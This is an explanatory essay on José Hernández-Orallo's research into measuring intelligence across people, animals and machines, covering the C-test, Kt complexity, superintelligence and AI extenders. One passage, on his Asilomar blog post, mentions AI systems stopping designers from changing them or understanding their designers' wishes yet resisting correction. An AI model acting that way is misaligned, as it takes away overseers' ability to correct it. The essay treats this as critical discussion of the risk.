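# José Hernández-Orallo on superintelligence, cognitive enhancement and the ethics of measuring minds

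## What does Hernández-Orallo mean by measuring all minds?

José Hernández-Orallo is a computer scientist who works on measuring intelligence in people, animals and machines. He is Director of Research at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge and a professor, on partial leave, at the Universitat Politècnica de València. He also contributes to the scientific panel of the European Union's AI Office. He covers the subject most fully in his book *The Measure of All Minds* (Cambridge University Press, 2017), which won a PROSE Award from the Association of American Publishers in 2018.

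Hernández-Orallo wants a science of measurement that produces numbers comparable across people, animals and programs. Existing methods do not. Psychologists have intelligence tests for people, researchers in animal cognition design separate tests for each species, and AI researchers mostly score a program on the task it was built for. In *Let's Talk AI with José Hernández-Orallo*, an interview with Barbara Steffen, he says that his book never defines intelligence and deals more with what does not work than with solutions. He prefers to speak of cognition because he can use the word without assuming that the system under study is intelligent.

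### The machine kingdom

Hernández-Orallo calls the set of all cognitive systems the machine kingdom. In *AI Evaluation* (2016), he wrote that these systems can be "individual or collective, either artificial, biological or hybrid". They include people, crows, chess programs, people with brain implants and swarms of robots. The name fits because his theory treats each as a computable system with limited resources that exchanges inputs and outputs with its surroundings.

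Hernández-Orallo calls the measurement of cognitive abilities across this whole kingdom "universal psychometrics". He uses "ability" to mean a property that lets its holder do well at a range of information-processing tasks. The ability is necessary for those tasks but may not be enough by itself. Driving a car, for example, takes spatial ability among other things.

Hernández-Orallo argues that even someone who only wants to evaluate AI should consider animals and human groups too, because the old categories no longer help. People with machine enhancements, machines that rely on human help and groups made up of both fit none of them. Universal tests are less efficient, however. An IQ test is quick because its designers know a great deal about the people who will sit it, and every assumption they drop makes the test slower or less precise. Hernández-Orallo therefore has no objection to specialised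 tests when the tester knows what kind of subject is taking them, and wants universal tests for the remaining cases.

### Why IQ tests fail for machines

An obvious shortcut would be to give machines the tests that already work on people. In 2011 Douglas Detterman, the editor of the journal *Intelligence*, proposed this for Watson, the IBM program that had just won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He and his colleagues would write a new battery of tests and give the computer a real IQ score. He doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody already had. (David Dowe, a computer scientist at Monash University in Australia, is a frequent co-author of his.)

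The earlier attempt was an undergraduate project that took about a quarter of a semester. Sanghi and Dowe (2003) described the program, some 960 lines of Perl code, in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*. It searched each question for keywords to identify its type, then ran a routine for that type. For a number series, it checked whether the numbers grew by a fixed amount, by a fixed ratio, or in one of a few other standard ways. For a missing word ending, it went through a list of 25,143 words. The program averaged 96.27 over twelve IQ tests, close to the human norm of 100, and scored above 100 on eight.

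That figure should be discounted somewhat. Sanghi and Dowe reformatted most of the questions by hand before entering them. When the program could not handle a type of question, such as pictures, they gave it the average score for a random guess. Its scores ranged from 112.5 on one test to 59 on another, and it struggled most with tests of language and general knowledge. Even with these caveats, the IQ test is still a poor test for machines, because a person with an IQ of 96 can hold a conversation and learn a trade, while this program could only answer the kinds of puzzle its programmer had foreseen.

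Dowe and Hernández-Orallo attribute the failure to the assumptions behind IQ tests. Most tests assume that the subject can read the instructions and respond at a normal human pace. These assumptions are sometimes false even for people. In *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013), Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give the example of the physicist Stephen Hawking, whose slow and limited means of responding would have held him back severely on a conventional test. A tester can usually spot such exceptions among people and allow for them, but almost any of the assumptions may be false for an unfamiliar machine.

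IQ scoring doesn't work for machines either. An IQ of 100 means average for an adult population, and test designers call an item difficult when few people in a sample solve it. Machines don't form a species whose scores could be averaged, which is why Hernández-Orallo and Dowe had already rejected the idea of a "machine IQ" in *Measuring universal intelligence* (2010). Human difficulty ratings needn't apply to machines, since a programmer could write one that fails every easy item and solves every hard one.

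The correlations between human test results don't carry over to machines either. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, which psychologists summarise as a general factor, g. In humans, success at completing series correlates closely with g, yet the little Perl program was good at exactly this task. Reading distorted letters presumably has very little to do with g, but for years websites could keep bots out with puzzles that required it, known as CAPTCHAs. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo object that if a panel of psychologists kept choosing items that current machines fail, it would have built an elaborate CAPTCHA, which tells humans from machines and needs replacing whenever the machines improve.

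### Difficulty and capability

If we cannot define a problem's difficulty by counting who fails it, we have to define it by the problem itself. In the interview with Steffen, Hernández-Orallo explains this with addition. Nobody can do every addition, since some sums have more digits than anyone could write down in a lifetime, so the statement "I can add" needs a limit. One way to set it is to rank sums by difficulty. The number of digits is a rough guide, though 11111 + 22222 is easy for its length because it involves no carrying. Someone who can add numbers of up to five digits in ten seconds then has a capability of five. Whatever sums come next, we can predict that this person will probably manage three digits and will not manage thirty. Another option is to work out what share of the sums a person is likely to meet they would get right, but that share changes with the mix of sums.

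He partly concedes the objection that difficulty seems to depend on who is trying. Making a cup of coffee is easy for a person and hard for a machine, while a complicated integral may be the other way round. He replies that these differences are mostly between tasks. Within a single task, the same instances tend to be hard for different kinds of system. Language models, like people, fail at addition more often as the numbers get longer. He hopes to base a universal scale of difficulty on this pattern, but that is an empirical bet, and he limits it to general systems. A pocket calculator doesn't follow the human pattern, because it adds eight-digit numbers as easily as two-digit ones.

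Hernández-Orallo (2018) gives the formal version in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. In one of his examples, researchers had a dolphin in Florida and a sea lion in Valencia judge which of two quantities was smaller or larger. Many other species have tried the same task, adult humans who can count find it trivial, and a short program with image recognition solves it perfectly. He uses this example to ask whether one can determine how hard a task is by analysing the task, without looking at how any population scored. He proposes defining difficulty as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find an acceptable solution, including the steps spent trying and checking candidates.

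### Kt complexity and the C-test

The mathematics behind this proposal is algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length is the object's Kolmogorov complexity. As a measure of difficulty it has two drawbacks: no general procedure can compute it, and it ignores how long the program has to run. A variant by the computer scientist Leonid Levin, Kt complexity, deals with both by charging for time:

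Kt(x) = min [ L(p) + log₂ S(p) ], over all programs p that output x

Here L(p) is the length of the program in bits and S(p) is the number of steps it runs for. Suppose two programs print the same string. One is 20 bits long and runs for 1,024 steps, which gives 20 + log₂ 1,024 = 30. The other is 25 bits long and runs for 8 steps, which gives 25 + log₂ 8 = 28. If no other program does better, the Kt complexity of the string is 28, even though a shorter program exists.

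The logarithm makes sense for a solver who knows nothing and has to try programs one after another. There are 2^L programs of length L, and running each for S steps takes 2^L × S steps in total. The binary logarithm of that product is L + log₂ S, so Kt is roughly the logarithm of the work it takes to find the program from scratch, and each further point of difficulty doubles the work.

In 1998 Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado used this measure to build the C-test, in which the subject has to continue a series of letters. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) gives three examples. At difficulty 9, the series a, d, g, j continues with m. At difficulty 12, a, a, z, c, y, e, x continues with g, because two series alternate, one stepping backwards (a, z, y, x) and the other forwards by twos (a, c, e, g). At difficulty 14, c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d continues with d. A program generates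 the series under conditions that make the right continuation indisputable. To score a subject, the tester multiplies the share of correct answers at each difficulty h by h^e and adds up the results. With e = 0 every level counts the same, and a larger e gives more credit for the hard ones.

The two researchers then gave the test to people, who also took some ordinary IQ tests. They used difficulties from 7 to 14 because series below 7 looked trivial to them and series above 14 were very hard. People did worse on series with higher calculated difficulty, and their C-test results correlated strongly with their IQ scores. This was encouraging because the researchers had set the difficulties without consulting a human sample, but the evidence is thin. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo call the procedure amateur, and their account gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the correlation.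 They also point out that many other difficult tasks correlate with IQ.

The scale's objectivity is also open to question, because the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language or, strictly, on the reference machine that runs it. Changing the machine provably shifts the values by no more than a constant, but that constant could matter a good deal for values as low as 7 or 14. The conditions on the series reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A 2017 review of *The Measure of All Minds* on the blog Bayesian Investor found almost no arbitrary cultural bias in the test apart from the choice of alphabet and its order.

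The same Perl program ended the C-test's use as a general test for machines. It solved some series of high complexity and could score slightly better than humans overall. According to Bayesian Investor, Hernández-Orallo accepts in the book that the test captures only the ability to infer the rule behind a sequence, which is too narrow to be called intelligence. The program also exposed a limit of the difficulty measure, Kt, which counts the work of finding a solution from nothing. The programmer had already worked out which kinds of rule to expect and written them into the program. A high score therefore shows intelligence only if we know how the subject got the solution.

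Hernández-Orallo still thinks that the mathematics explains what many IQ items measure, and the book's chapter *Intelligence and Algorithmic Information Theory* (2017) uses it to generate similar exercises. For machines he moved on to interactive tasks, including an adaptive universal test that he designed with Dowe, and he had to change the theory to fit them. In a letter series, the problem and its solution are the same thing, a program that generates the letters. In an interactive task, the solution can be much simpler than the task. An enormous maze, for example, is hardly difficult if anyone can reach the exit by walking straight ahead. Hernández-Orallo therefore bases difficulty on the complexity of the simplest acceptable solution rather than the complexity of the task. Others have kept to the older idea of testing by inference and compression. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim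 and colleagues, presents a recent test for AI models that makes no reference to human answers and is based on the mathematics of randomness and optimal inference.

### Generality

A capability is specific to one kind of task. A system tested on many kinds of task gets an ability profile, which is a set of scores for separate abilities. Hernández-Orallo's later ADeLe scales describe language models in this form. Profiles can be used to distinguish how capable a system is from how general it is, which the phrase "general intelligence" conflates. Generality means how evenly a system succeeds across different kinds of task of similar difficulty.

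If ten kinds of task are measured on a common scale, a system that reaches difficulty 3 in all ten has the same total as one that reaches 30 in one and 0 in the rest, but the first is fully general and the second is not general at all. Hernández-Orallo says that when he first worked on metrics of generality, people did not see the point because they assumed that a more general system must be more capable. His counterexample is an assistant who can do many kinds of simple task, such as fetching things, writing things up and running errands. In the interview with Steffen, which dates from the early years of ChatGPT, he described language models in the same way: "A lot of breadth, but not a lot of depth." The models have gained a great deal of depth since then, so the description is out of date, but the distinction between breadth and depth still applies.

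In humans, Spearman's law of diminishing returns holds that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among abler people, so the general factor, g, accounts for less of the variation in their scores. According to Bayesian Investor's account of the book, Hernández-Orallo conjectures that minds in general show the opposite pattern, with the general factor growing stronger as intelligence increases. Abler minds would then also tend to be more general.

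This is hard to test, partly for a reason he gave in his own argument against machine IQ. A general factor is a statistic about a population, and he and Dowe had doubted that there is a sensible population of machines to sample, or that machines have a g factor at all. Ability would look narrow in a sample full of chess engines and calculators but broad in a sample of recent language models. Measuring the generality of one system at a time avoids some of this difficulty, because it needs no correlations across a population. But a claim about what abler minds tend to be like still depends on which minds one counts.

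### Potential ability

The tests in this section measure what a system can do now, but people often judge animals and other people by what they could become. A newborn baby, who would fail nearly all of these tests, is the clearest example. In 2013 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe extended the idea to machines. For them, potential ability concerns how quickly, and how probably, a system would gain an ability it lacks today. They define it both for machines that interact with their surroundings and for machines that do not, and they distinguish permanent from temporary potential.

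Potential is harder to measure than present ability because there is no performance to observe yet. Giving a system sums shows whether it can add, but judging whether it could learn to add means considering the environments in which it might develop, since good training can speed up learning and bad training can spoil it. The answer therefore depends on which environments one thinks likely, just as the share of correct sums depended on the mix of sums. Ranking the sums by difficulty removed that dependence for present ability, but it is not clear that anything comparable exists for environments.

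Another complication is that testing can train the subject. Testers can reset some programs after each trial, but not an animal or a person, who may finish the test with more ability than they started with. Abilities also build on one another. It seems difficult to multiply without being able to add, so forecasting one ability requires a theory of which others must come first. In 2016, Hernández-Orallo described the work on such dependencies, and on potential intelligence generally, as still at a very early stage. The 2013 paper also discusses whether designers should aim for machines that are intelligent from the start or machines that could become intelligent.

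## Does he think intelligence has a limit, and could a superintelligence be measured?

Hernández-Orallo does not think intelligence stops anywhere near the human level. When Steffen asked him in the interview how far AI could surpass human abilities, he set timing aside and replied that anything computable is possible: "I think the only limits are given by physics." That leaves open how much computation a greater intelligence would need, and how anyone could measure it.

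### One policy for every solvable task

In the early fourteenth century the Majorcan philosopher Ramon Llull wrote the *Ars Generalis Ultima*, an "ultimate general art" meant to be more general than any other. In *General Intelligence* (2017), a chapter of *The Measure of All Minds*, Hernández-Orallo restates Llull's ambition as a question about computation, asking whether one policy (a program for deciding what to do) could be good enough for every solvable task. His book does not define intelligence, but he told Steffen, alluding to Llull, that intelligence is "what solves all solvable problems".

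Whether a task is solvable depends on a tolerance, which is how far a policy's average result may fall short of perfect. A task is solvable if some policy with finite resources stays within the tolerance. If none does, its difficulty is infinite. For example, no policy can average 90% accuracy in predicting fair coin flips, so the task is unsolvable at that tolerance, but any method of guessing solves it if the tolerance allows 50% accuracy.

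The tolerance also affects how hard a solvable task is. Hernández-Orallo shows this with the task from the dolphin study, in which the subject picks the panel with fewer dots. Instead of counting, one of his simulated solvers places random points on each panel and picks the panel where fewer of them land on a dot. It scores about 0.87 with 100 points per panel and about 0.75 with 10. Many animal studies treat 80% correct as success, so by that standard only the 100-point version solves the task.

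Standard theory already had a partial answer to Llull's question. In 1973 Levin described a search that solves any problem that has a solution and whose answers a computer can check. In each round k, it runs every program of length L, up to k bits, for 2^(k − L) steps and checks the output. Short programs get more time than long ones, and a slow program can't hold up the rest. If a program of L bits can produce the answer and have it checked within S steps, the search finds it by round L + log₂ S. In the earlier Kt example, the search would therefore get the answer from the longer but faster program first, in round 28. The shorter program would take until round 30.

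In *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), another chapter of the book, Hernández-Orallo extends this idea from single answers to policies for interactive tasks. Checking a policy is harder than checking an answer in Levin's setting, because a policy may succeed once by luck. He therefore adds a term for the number of repetitions needed to confirm, at a chosen confidence level, that the policy is good enough.

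A general solver for such tasks could try every program as often as necessary and then stick with the best one. Given unlimited trials, this single short program would be acceptable for every solvable task, because its early failures would become negligible in the average. But then no task could be harder than this program is long, and the scale could no longer distinguish between harder tasks. Hernández-Orallo calls the strategy "of not much practical use" and prefers to count a limited number of trials, so that the effort of searching counts. The strategy also assumes that the solver can always try again, but Hernández-Orallo and Dowe point out that many real environments give no second chance.

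### What the search costs

In a blind search, finding a solution of Kt complexity k takes about 2^k steps. Difficulty 14, the hardest level that people faced in the C-test, takes about 16,000 steps, a trivial number for a computer. Difficulty 50 takes about 10^15. A machine performing 10^18 steps per second would reach roughly difficulty 85 in a year. A thousand such machines would reach about 95 in the same time, because a thousand is about 2^10.

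This is relevant to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better successors, which do the same even faster. If the gains came only from more computing power, each generation would need a thousand times as much hardware as the last to gain another ten units. Reviewing the book, Bayesian Investor inferred from this argument that at least one part of intelligence needs exponentially growing resources for linear gains. The reviewer became more confident that a sudden explosion would require a "hardware overhang", a large stock of existing computing power that a new program could take over. But the book also persuaded the reviewer that such an overhang was more likely than they had thought.

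The argument is weaker than it looks, because part of the result follows from the choice of scale. Difficulty is a logarithm of the number of steps, so the steps must grow exponentially with it. This growth matters only if the scale tracks something we care about. The reviewer thinks the scale is close enough to IQ for the conclusion to apply there too, but adds that linear gains in IQ don't translate simply into "ability at world domination". Small gains can matter a great deal when success is all or nothing. If breaking a certain code has difficulty 85, a solver that improves from 84 to 86 goes from reading none of the messages to reading all of them.

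Blind search is also close to the worst way to solve a problem. Hernández-Orallo notes that searching through all programs can be wasteful when the task gives feedback. Suppose a solver has to reproduce a long text and sees the correct text after each attempt. If it has memory, it needs only a short instruction to copy what it saw last time, whereas without memory it needs a program that contains the whole text in some compressed form.

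Knowledge shortens the search in the same way. If a solver already has a library of useful routines, and the solution is ten bits shorter when written with them, the solver gains as much as it would from a thousandfold increase in computing power. The derivation puts no limit on how quickly AI systems could find such routines, so although it counts against an intelligence explosion driven by hardware alone, it has little bearing on one driven by better methods.

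### A measure with a maximum

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, proposed a measure of intelligence in 2007 that does have a highest possible score. They consider an agent, π, in every computable environment, μ, and add up its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and Legg and Hutter cap it at 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Since the weights add to no more than 1, no agent can score above 1. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, would score highest, but no real computer can run it in full.

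This maximum comes from the way the measure adds up results, and it does not show that abilities have a limit. But it would make the measure a poor test of superintelligence. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe calculate that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that had mastered only those would score close to the maximum, leaving only the remaining 5% to distinguish it from a person, or a person from a superintelligence. They also object that a genius who was clumsy at simple things would score badly.

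The C-test's difficulty scale has no such ceiling, because there is always a harder series, just as there is always a longer sum. Together with his remark about physics, this suggests fairly clearly that he thinks ability has no highest level in principle, but that any real mind can do only a finite amount of computation, and that what it can achieve with that computation depends on what it already knows.

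### Bostrom and "human-level" AI

According to Bayesian Investor, Hernández-Orallo complains in the book that Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lacks rigour. The reviewer replies that most authors who made this complaint would be demanding rigour selectively, but that Hernández-Orallo seems to apply the standard consistently, "even when that implies not tackling the most important problems we face". This is a fair description of the trade-off. Bostrom asks what a mind far beyond ours might do, and nobody can wait for a finished theory of measurement before thinking about that. But claims about how fast such a mind would improve are hard to assess when nobody has said what quantity would be improving.

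Hernández-Orallo wrote *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), a post on his publisher's blog, just after attending a conference on AI safety at Asilomar in California. He listed the worries he had heard there, such as a system taking its goal too literally, stopping its designers from changing it, or treating people as a resource. He argued that avoiding such behaviour takes intelligence, since a system has to foresee consequences and understand what others value. He therefore thought the nearer danger was autonomous systems that are not intelligent enough, and asked whether we should fear "supersilly robots".

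That works well for the robot that misunderstands its orders, but less well for a system that resists correction, because a system may understand perfectly what its designers want and still pursue something else. Hernández-Orallo partly allows for this when he writes that in the longer term we have to be wary of truly intelligent systems with autonomy. His concern there is inequality. He thinks the variance of intelligence matters more than its quantity, because differences in cognitive power have often accompanied domination, in evolution and in human history.

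In the same post he questions the phrase "human-level (machine) intelligence". He argues that intelligence is a conglomerate of features and that the animal kingdom shows it has no gold standard. Human abilities also keep changing, he says, because technology enhances some people's abilities and lets other people's waste away, and because people increasingly work in hybrid groups with machines. The objection also applies to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as a mind that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, since that definition needs a human baseline too. The choice of baseline matters less there, though. Whether a system equals a human may well depend on which human one picks, but a system far ahead of every person and every team in nearly every field would count as superintelligent whichever baseline one chose.

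Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues would prefer to define general AI by its generality up to a given level of difficulty, which they derive from the resources the tasks require and which need not be the human level. They suggest that this could help with safety, because developers could build a general system and limit its capability by limiting its resources.

### A test for any level

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe set out to design a test that could score any present or future system "up to and beyond human intelligence". It had to work for slow and fast subjects and give an approximate score whenever the examiner stopped it. The subject repeatedly sees something, acts and receives a reward. In one of their illustrations, a chimpanzee faces three buttons and three cells, one of which contains a ball. If it presses the button that matches the ball's cell, it gets a banana.

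The test adapts to the subject's level. Insa Cabrera (2011), in *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, a master's thesis that Hernández-Orallo supervised, explains why with an example about mazes. If the examiner starts with an almost empty maze and adds one wall at a time, the test soon reaches the level of a donkey. A human has to go through all the donkey's mazes before reaching an interesting one, which takes a long time. A superintelligence would have to wait even longer, so the test has to jump ahead when the subject does well.

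An interactive test has an important advantage above the human level because a program runs the environment and hands out the rewards, so the examiner does not need to know the best way to behave in it. But a more complex environment is not always harder. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe describe an environment that is simple everywhere except behind one particular sequence of n actions. With two choices at each step, a subject that acts at random has one chance in 2^n of finding the complicated part. An examiner could keep making that part more complex without making the test harder in practice.

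### People against Q-learning

The first trial with people and a machine used a simplified, non-adaptive version of the test. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tested 20 people aged 20 to 50 from a university department, including doctoral students, researchers and lecturers. They compared the results with those of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error which action works best in each situation.

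Each subject moved around small networks of cells. Two other characters, Good and Evil, moved through the same cells in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards. Nobody told the subjects which was which. The test had seven exercises, with three to nine cells and 350 moves in all. The researchers expected it to take people about 20 minutes. Rewards ran from −1 to 1, and a subject who moved at random could expect to average 0.

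The people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both did worse when Good and Evil followed more complex patterns (the correlation between complexity and reward was −0.26 for the people and −0.44 for Q-learning). This partly supports the idea that one measure of complexity can predict difficulty for very different subjects, although the link was fairly weak for people.

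Several things favoured the machine. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning and kept the best. The people had to work out the mechanics, and most said in a questionnaire that they had not understood them until halfway through. They also found the patterns hard to memorise and the coloured cells distracting. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not think these problems explained everything. They also suspected the choice of environments, which favoured very simple patterns and left almost no room for social behaviour or for building on earlier knowledge. They concluded that a test may work for humans and machines separately but still fail to place them on one scale.

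The way they reached this verdict poses a problem for measuring superintelligence. Insa Cabrera writes that the results cannot settle whether humans are more intelligent than this algorithm, but that everyone assumes, without any test, that they are far ahead of it. The researchers could tell that the test was faulty because they already knew roughly what the scores should be. Nobody would know what a superintelligence should score, so if such a test ranked one level with a clever student, we might believe it.

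The thesis discusses one remedy, which is to put the systems being tested into each other's environments. Difficulty would then rise with the strength of the competition, without anyone having to design it. Chess already works this way, since programs that no human can beat still get ratings from playing one another. However, these ratings only rank the competitors and don't measure how hard a task any of them could solve.

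### Checking answers that nobody could produce

Hernández-Orallo's group has since moved from miniature worlds to the kinds of questions that AI developers use in benchmarks. Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published the ADeLe scales in the *Nature* paper *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*. The scales use written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, and a system's results show how far up each scale it can go. The aim is to explain why a system fails and predict how it will do on new questions. The scales can in principle extend past human performance, but only if someone can supply questions for the upper levels and tell right answers from wrong ones.

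An examiner can sometimes test a subject on a problem that the examiner could never have solved. In the C-test, the examiner starts with a rule and generates a series from it, while the subject has to work back from the series to the rule. Similarly, someone can multiply two large prime numbers and set the product as a factoring problem that they could not have solved themselves.

An examiner who asks for a mathematical proof does not even need to start from a known answer. If an AI system writes a proof for Lean, a program that checks each logical step, people can confirm that the proof is correct even if they could not have written it. They still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, but that is usually far less work.

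If specialists had tried the same problem for years and failed, a correct proof would show that the system had gone beyond what people had managed, but not how far. Hernández-Orallo defines difficulty by the simplest acceptable solution, and the system may not have found the simplest one. The length and running time of its solution therefore give only an upper limit on the problem's difficulty. If someone later finds a much shorter solution, the problem was easier than it looked, and the system's score has to come down.

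Checking answers is often harder outside mathematics and programming. Hernández-Orallo told Steffen that even experts increasingly struggle to judge whether a powerful system is right, and that AI needs "verifiers" as well as generators. He is working on what he calls assessors, separate models that predict whether a system will fail at a given request. They could warn users about unreliable answers, but an assessor that learns from past successes and failures needs someone to grade those first. He adds that people disagree about the right answer to some questions, especially those about society. An examiner could therefore have solid evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics but no agreed way to test for it in politics.

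## How should humans enhanced by technology be measured?

Hernández-Orallo objected to the phrase "human-level" AI partly because people's abilities keep changing as they adopt new technology. These changes also make people harder to test. Banning phones from an exam puts candidates in a situation they rarely meet elsewhere, but if phones are allowed, the exam may largely test the phone. Hernández-Orallo approaches this problem using a philosophical theory that a mind can include things outside the skull.

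### The extended mind

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the extended mind thesis in 1998. In their best-known example, Inga and Otto want to visit a museum. Inga remembers where it is, while Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks it up in a notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the information in it is part of his mind. They generalise this as the parity principle, which holds that if we would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, we should also call it thinking when it happens outside.

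Otto's notebook qualifies as part of his mind because he always has it, can consult it easily and trusts what he reads in it. Some critics reply that a notebook works too differently from human memory to count. Others object that these conditions are so loose that a person's mind would include a whole library. In *AI Extenders and the Ethics of Mental Health* (2021), Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, a philosopher who worked with him in Cambridge, add that parity fits AI badly, because AI is useful largely for doing things that no brain can do. They prefer a later version of the thesis, in which the tool and the brain may contribute different things as long as they work closely together.

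A tester can compare how Otto does with and without his notebook, whether the notebook is part of his mind or just a very useful object. This dispute matters more when we ask who deserves the credit for the result.

### What counts as an AI extender

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's *AI Extenders* (2019) defines a cognitive extender as a physical or virtual external element that is coupled to a person's thinking and improves it. The definition also requires that when the element is removed, "all – or more than – its positive effect is lost". An AI extender is a cognitive extender that runs on AI.

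Drugs do not count as extenders because they act inside the brain, even though their benefit may stop when the person stops taking them. A new word or rule of thumb does not count either, since someone who has learned it no longer needs the source. Handing over a task completely, such as giving a novel to a translation program and collecting the finished text, is also excluded. The same program can become an extender for a translator who uses it regularly, knows where it tends to fail and corrects it as they go. Hernández-Orallo and Vold expect the two together to do much better than either alone.

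They write A for the person and E for the tool:

- A[E] is a person extended by a tool, whom we treat as one individual.
- A + E is a team, in which the person and the system remain separate.
- A ← E means that the system has replaced the person.
- A[∅] is the person after the tool has gone.

The line between A[E] and A + E depends on autonomy. For Hernández-Orallo and Vold, an extender does not pursue its own tasks, and the user stays in control. Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject this restriction. They also object that the definition makes every extension an enhancement. Both objections seem fair. AI agents can now do long tasks by themselves, and someone may still rely on one all day. An extension can also do harm. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, imagine Jari, whose memory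 device sometimes gives him vivid images of events that never happened. The notation can still represent this case, because A[E] can score below A.

### A worked example

In an invented example, an analyst scores 60 on a reasoning test before she starts using an AI tool. A year later she scores 80 with the tool. Her employer then cancels the subscription, and she scores 45.

| Condition | Score |
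|---|---|
| A (before the tool) | 60 |
| A[E] (with the tool) | 80 |
| A[∅] (after losing it) | 45 |

She gained 80 − 60 = 20 points from the tool and lost 80 − 45 = 35 when it was removed. The 15-point difference is original ability that has atrophied, assuming nothing else changed during the year. The tool meets the definition of an extender because she lost more than it had given her. If she had fallen back to exactly 60, it would still be an extender, but without atrophy. If she had kept 70, she would have learned something from the tool, and on a strict reading it would not be an extender, however much she relied on it. This is odd, since a good tool might both help its user and teach her.

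No single score describes this person. The 80 predicts her work on a normal day, the 45 predicts her work during an outage, and the 60 is a record of what she could once do alone. Their average, about 62, is close to her original score, so it doesn't show that she now does better with the technology and worse without it. Each ability in her profile would also need its own three scores, because a tool might improve her writing while her arithmetic declined.

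Even testing her with and without the tool can mislead if both tests take place today. The tool would appear to add 35 points, though 15 of them only replace ability she used to have. By this measure, a tool that eroded more of her own ability would look more useful. Detecting the loss requires a score recorded before she started using the tool.

### With or without the tool?

In 2019 Hernández-Orallo and Vold asked whether college exams, job interviews and IQ tests should assess A[E] or A[∅], and left the question open. In *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, a later chapter for the OECD, Hernández-Orallo answers that people should take tests with their tools, since they can do more with them. He points out that many mathematics exams already allow calculators and that almost nobody writes without a spell-checker. Heersmink and Simon Knight (2018) discuss a similar argument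 by the philosopher Michael Wheeler, who would let students use technology in exams.

A case from medicine supports them. Vold and Hernández-Orallo describe a group of Alzheimer's patients who did so badly on standard tests that their doctors expected to move them into full-time hospital care. Yet the patients were living alone in a city and coping. The doctors visited and found homes full of labels, notes, open storage cabinets and family photographs marked with names. The tests had measured something close to A[∅], but the doctors needed to know A[E], how the patients managed at home. The low scores were still informative because they showed how much the patients stood to lose if they moved away from these aids.

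It is less clear that such aids make anyone more intelligent. Heersmink (2015), in *Extended mind and cognitive enhancement*, borrows a distinction between the "system view" and the "personal view" from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. A pilot with a checklist forgets fewer steps, so on the system view the checklist enhances memory. On the personal view, the pilot's memory is no better, and the checklist has merely replaced remembering with reading.

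Vold and Hernández-Orallo favour assessing the person and the technology together, as one system. They imagine Lewis, a ten-year-old with ADHD whose AI device helps him to concentrate, and argue that he deserves credit for his better exam results even though he could not get them without the device. That is persuasive as long as the device only keeps him on task. If it also supplied the answers, his teachers could infer little from the exam about what he had learned, yet he might depend on the device just as closely. Whether an exam should allow a tool therefore depends on what the examiner wants to find out, as well as on how tightly the tool is coupled to its user.

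In *Enhancement and assessment in the AI age* (2025), Hernández-Orallo imagines a future in which AI has every human skill and people mostly work in hybrids and collectives. He would judge an individual, human or machine, by what they contribute to the human-machine teams they are expected to join.

This could give the analyst a very different result. Her 80 with the tool becomes the team's score, and if the tool alone would get 78, she contributes 2 points. A colleague who reasons less well unaided but is better at noticing the tool's mistakes might bring the team to 85 and contribute 7. An employer would rather have the colleague, but neither an unaided test nor the analyst's 80 would have shown why.

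But a person's contribution depends on the system they work with. If the next version of the tool scores 90 by itself and the analyst can't improve on it, her contribution drops to zero although she hasn't changed. Hernández-Orallo rejected IQ scores for machines partly because they depend on a comparison population, and measuring contribution creates a similar dependence. Testing people with several systems would reduce it, but would not help much in the future he imagines, where people may have nothing to add to a team's output. He thinks some skills would still be useful then, especially for people who want to understand and influence their world, but a team's output seems a poor measure of those skills.

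### Cognitive atrophy

In the interview, Hernández-Orallo and Steffen also discuss what AI may do to its users, which Hernández-Orallo calls his primary concern. He compares it to how people have become physically weaker by relying on cars. He worries about motivation as much as ability, because people may see no reason to work hard and learn if a system can do everything for them.

Hernández-Orallo accepts the loss of some skills. In the OECD chapter he even calls the loss of factual memory to internet search "empowering", provided that the technology does not fail. That condition is important, because the analyst would drop from 80 to 45 if the technology failed.

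Experiments now show fairly consistently that people can do worse after losing AI help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people doing maths problems or reading comprehension. Those with AI did better at first, but once they lost access, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it. The effect appeared after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use, which is hardly long enough for skills to decay, so it fits Hernández-Orallo's worry about motivation better than his worry about atrophy.

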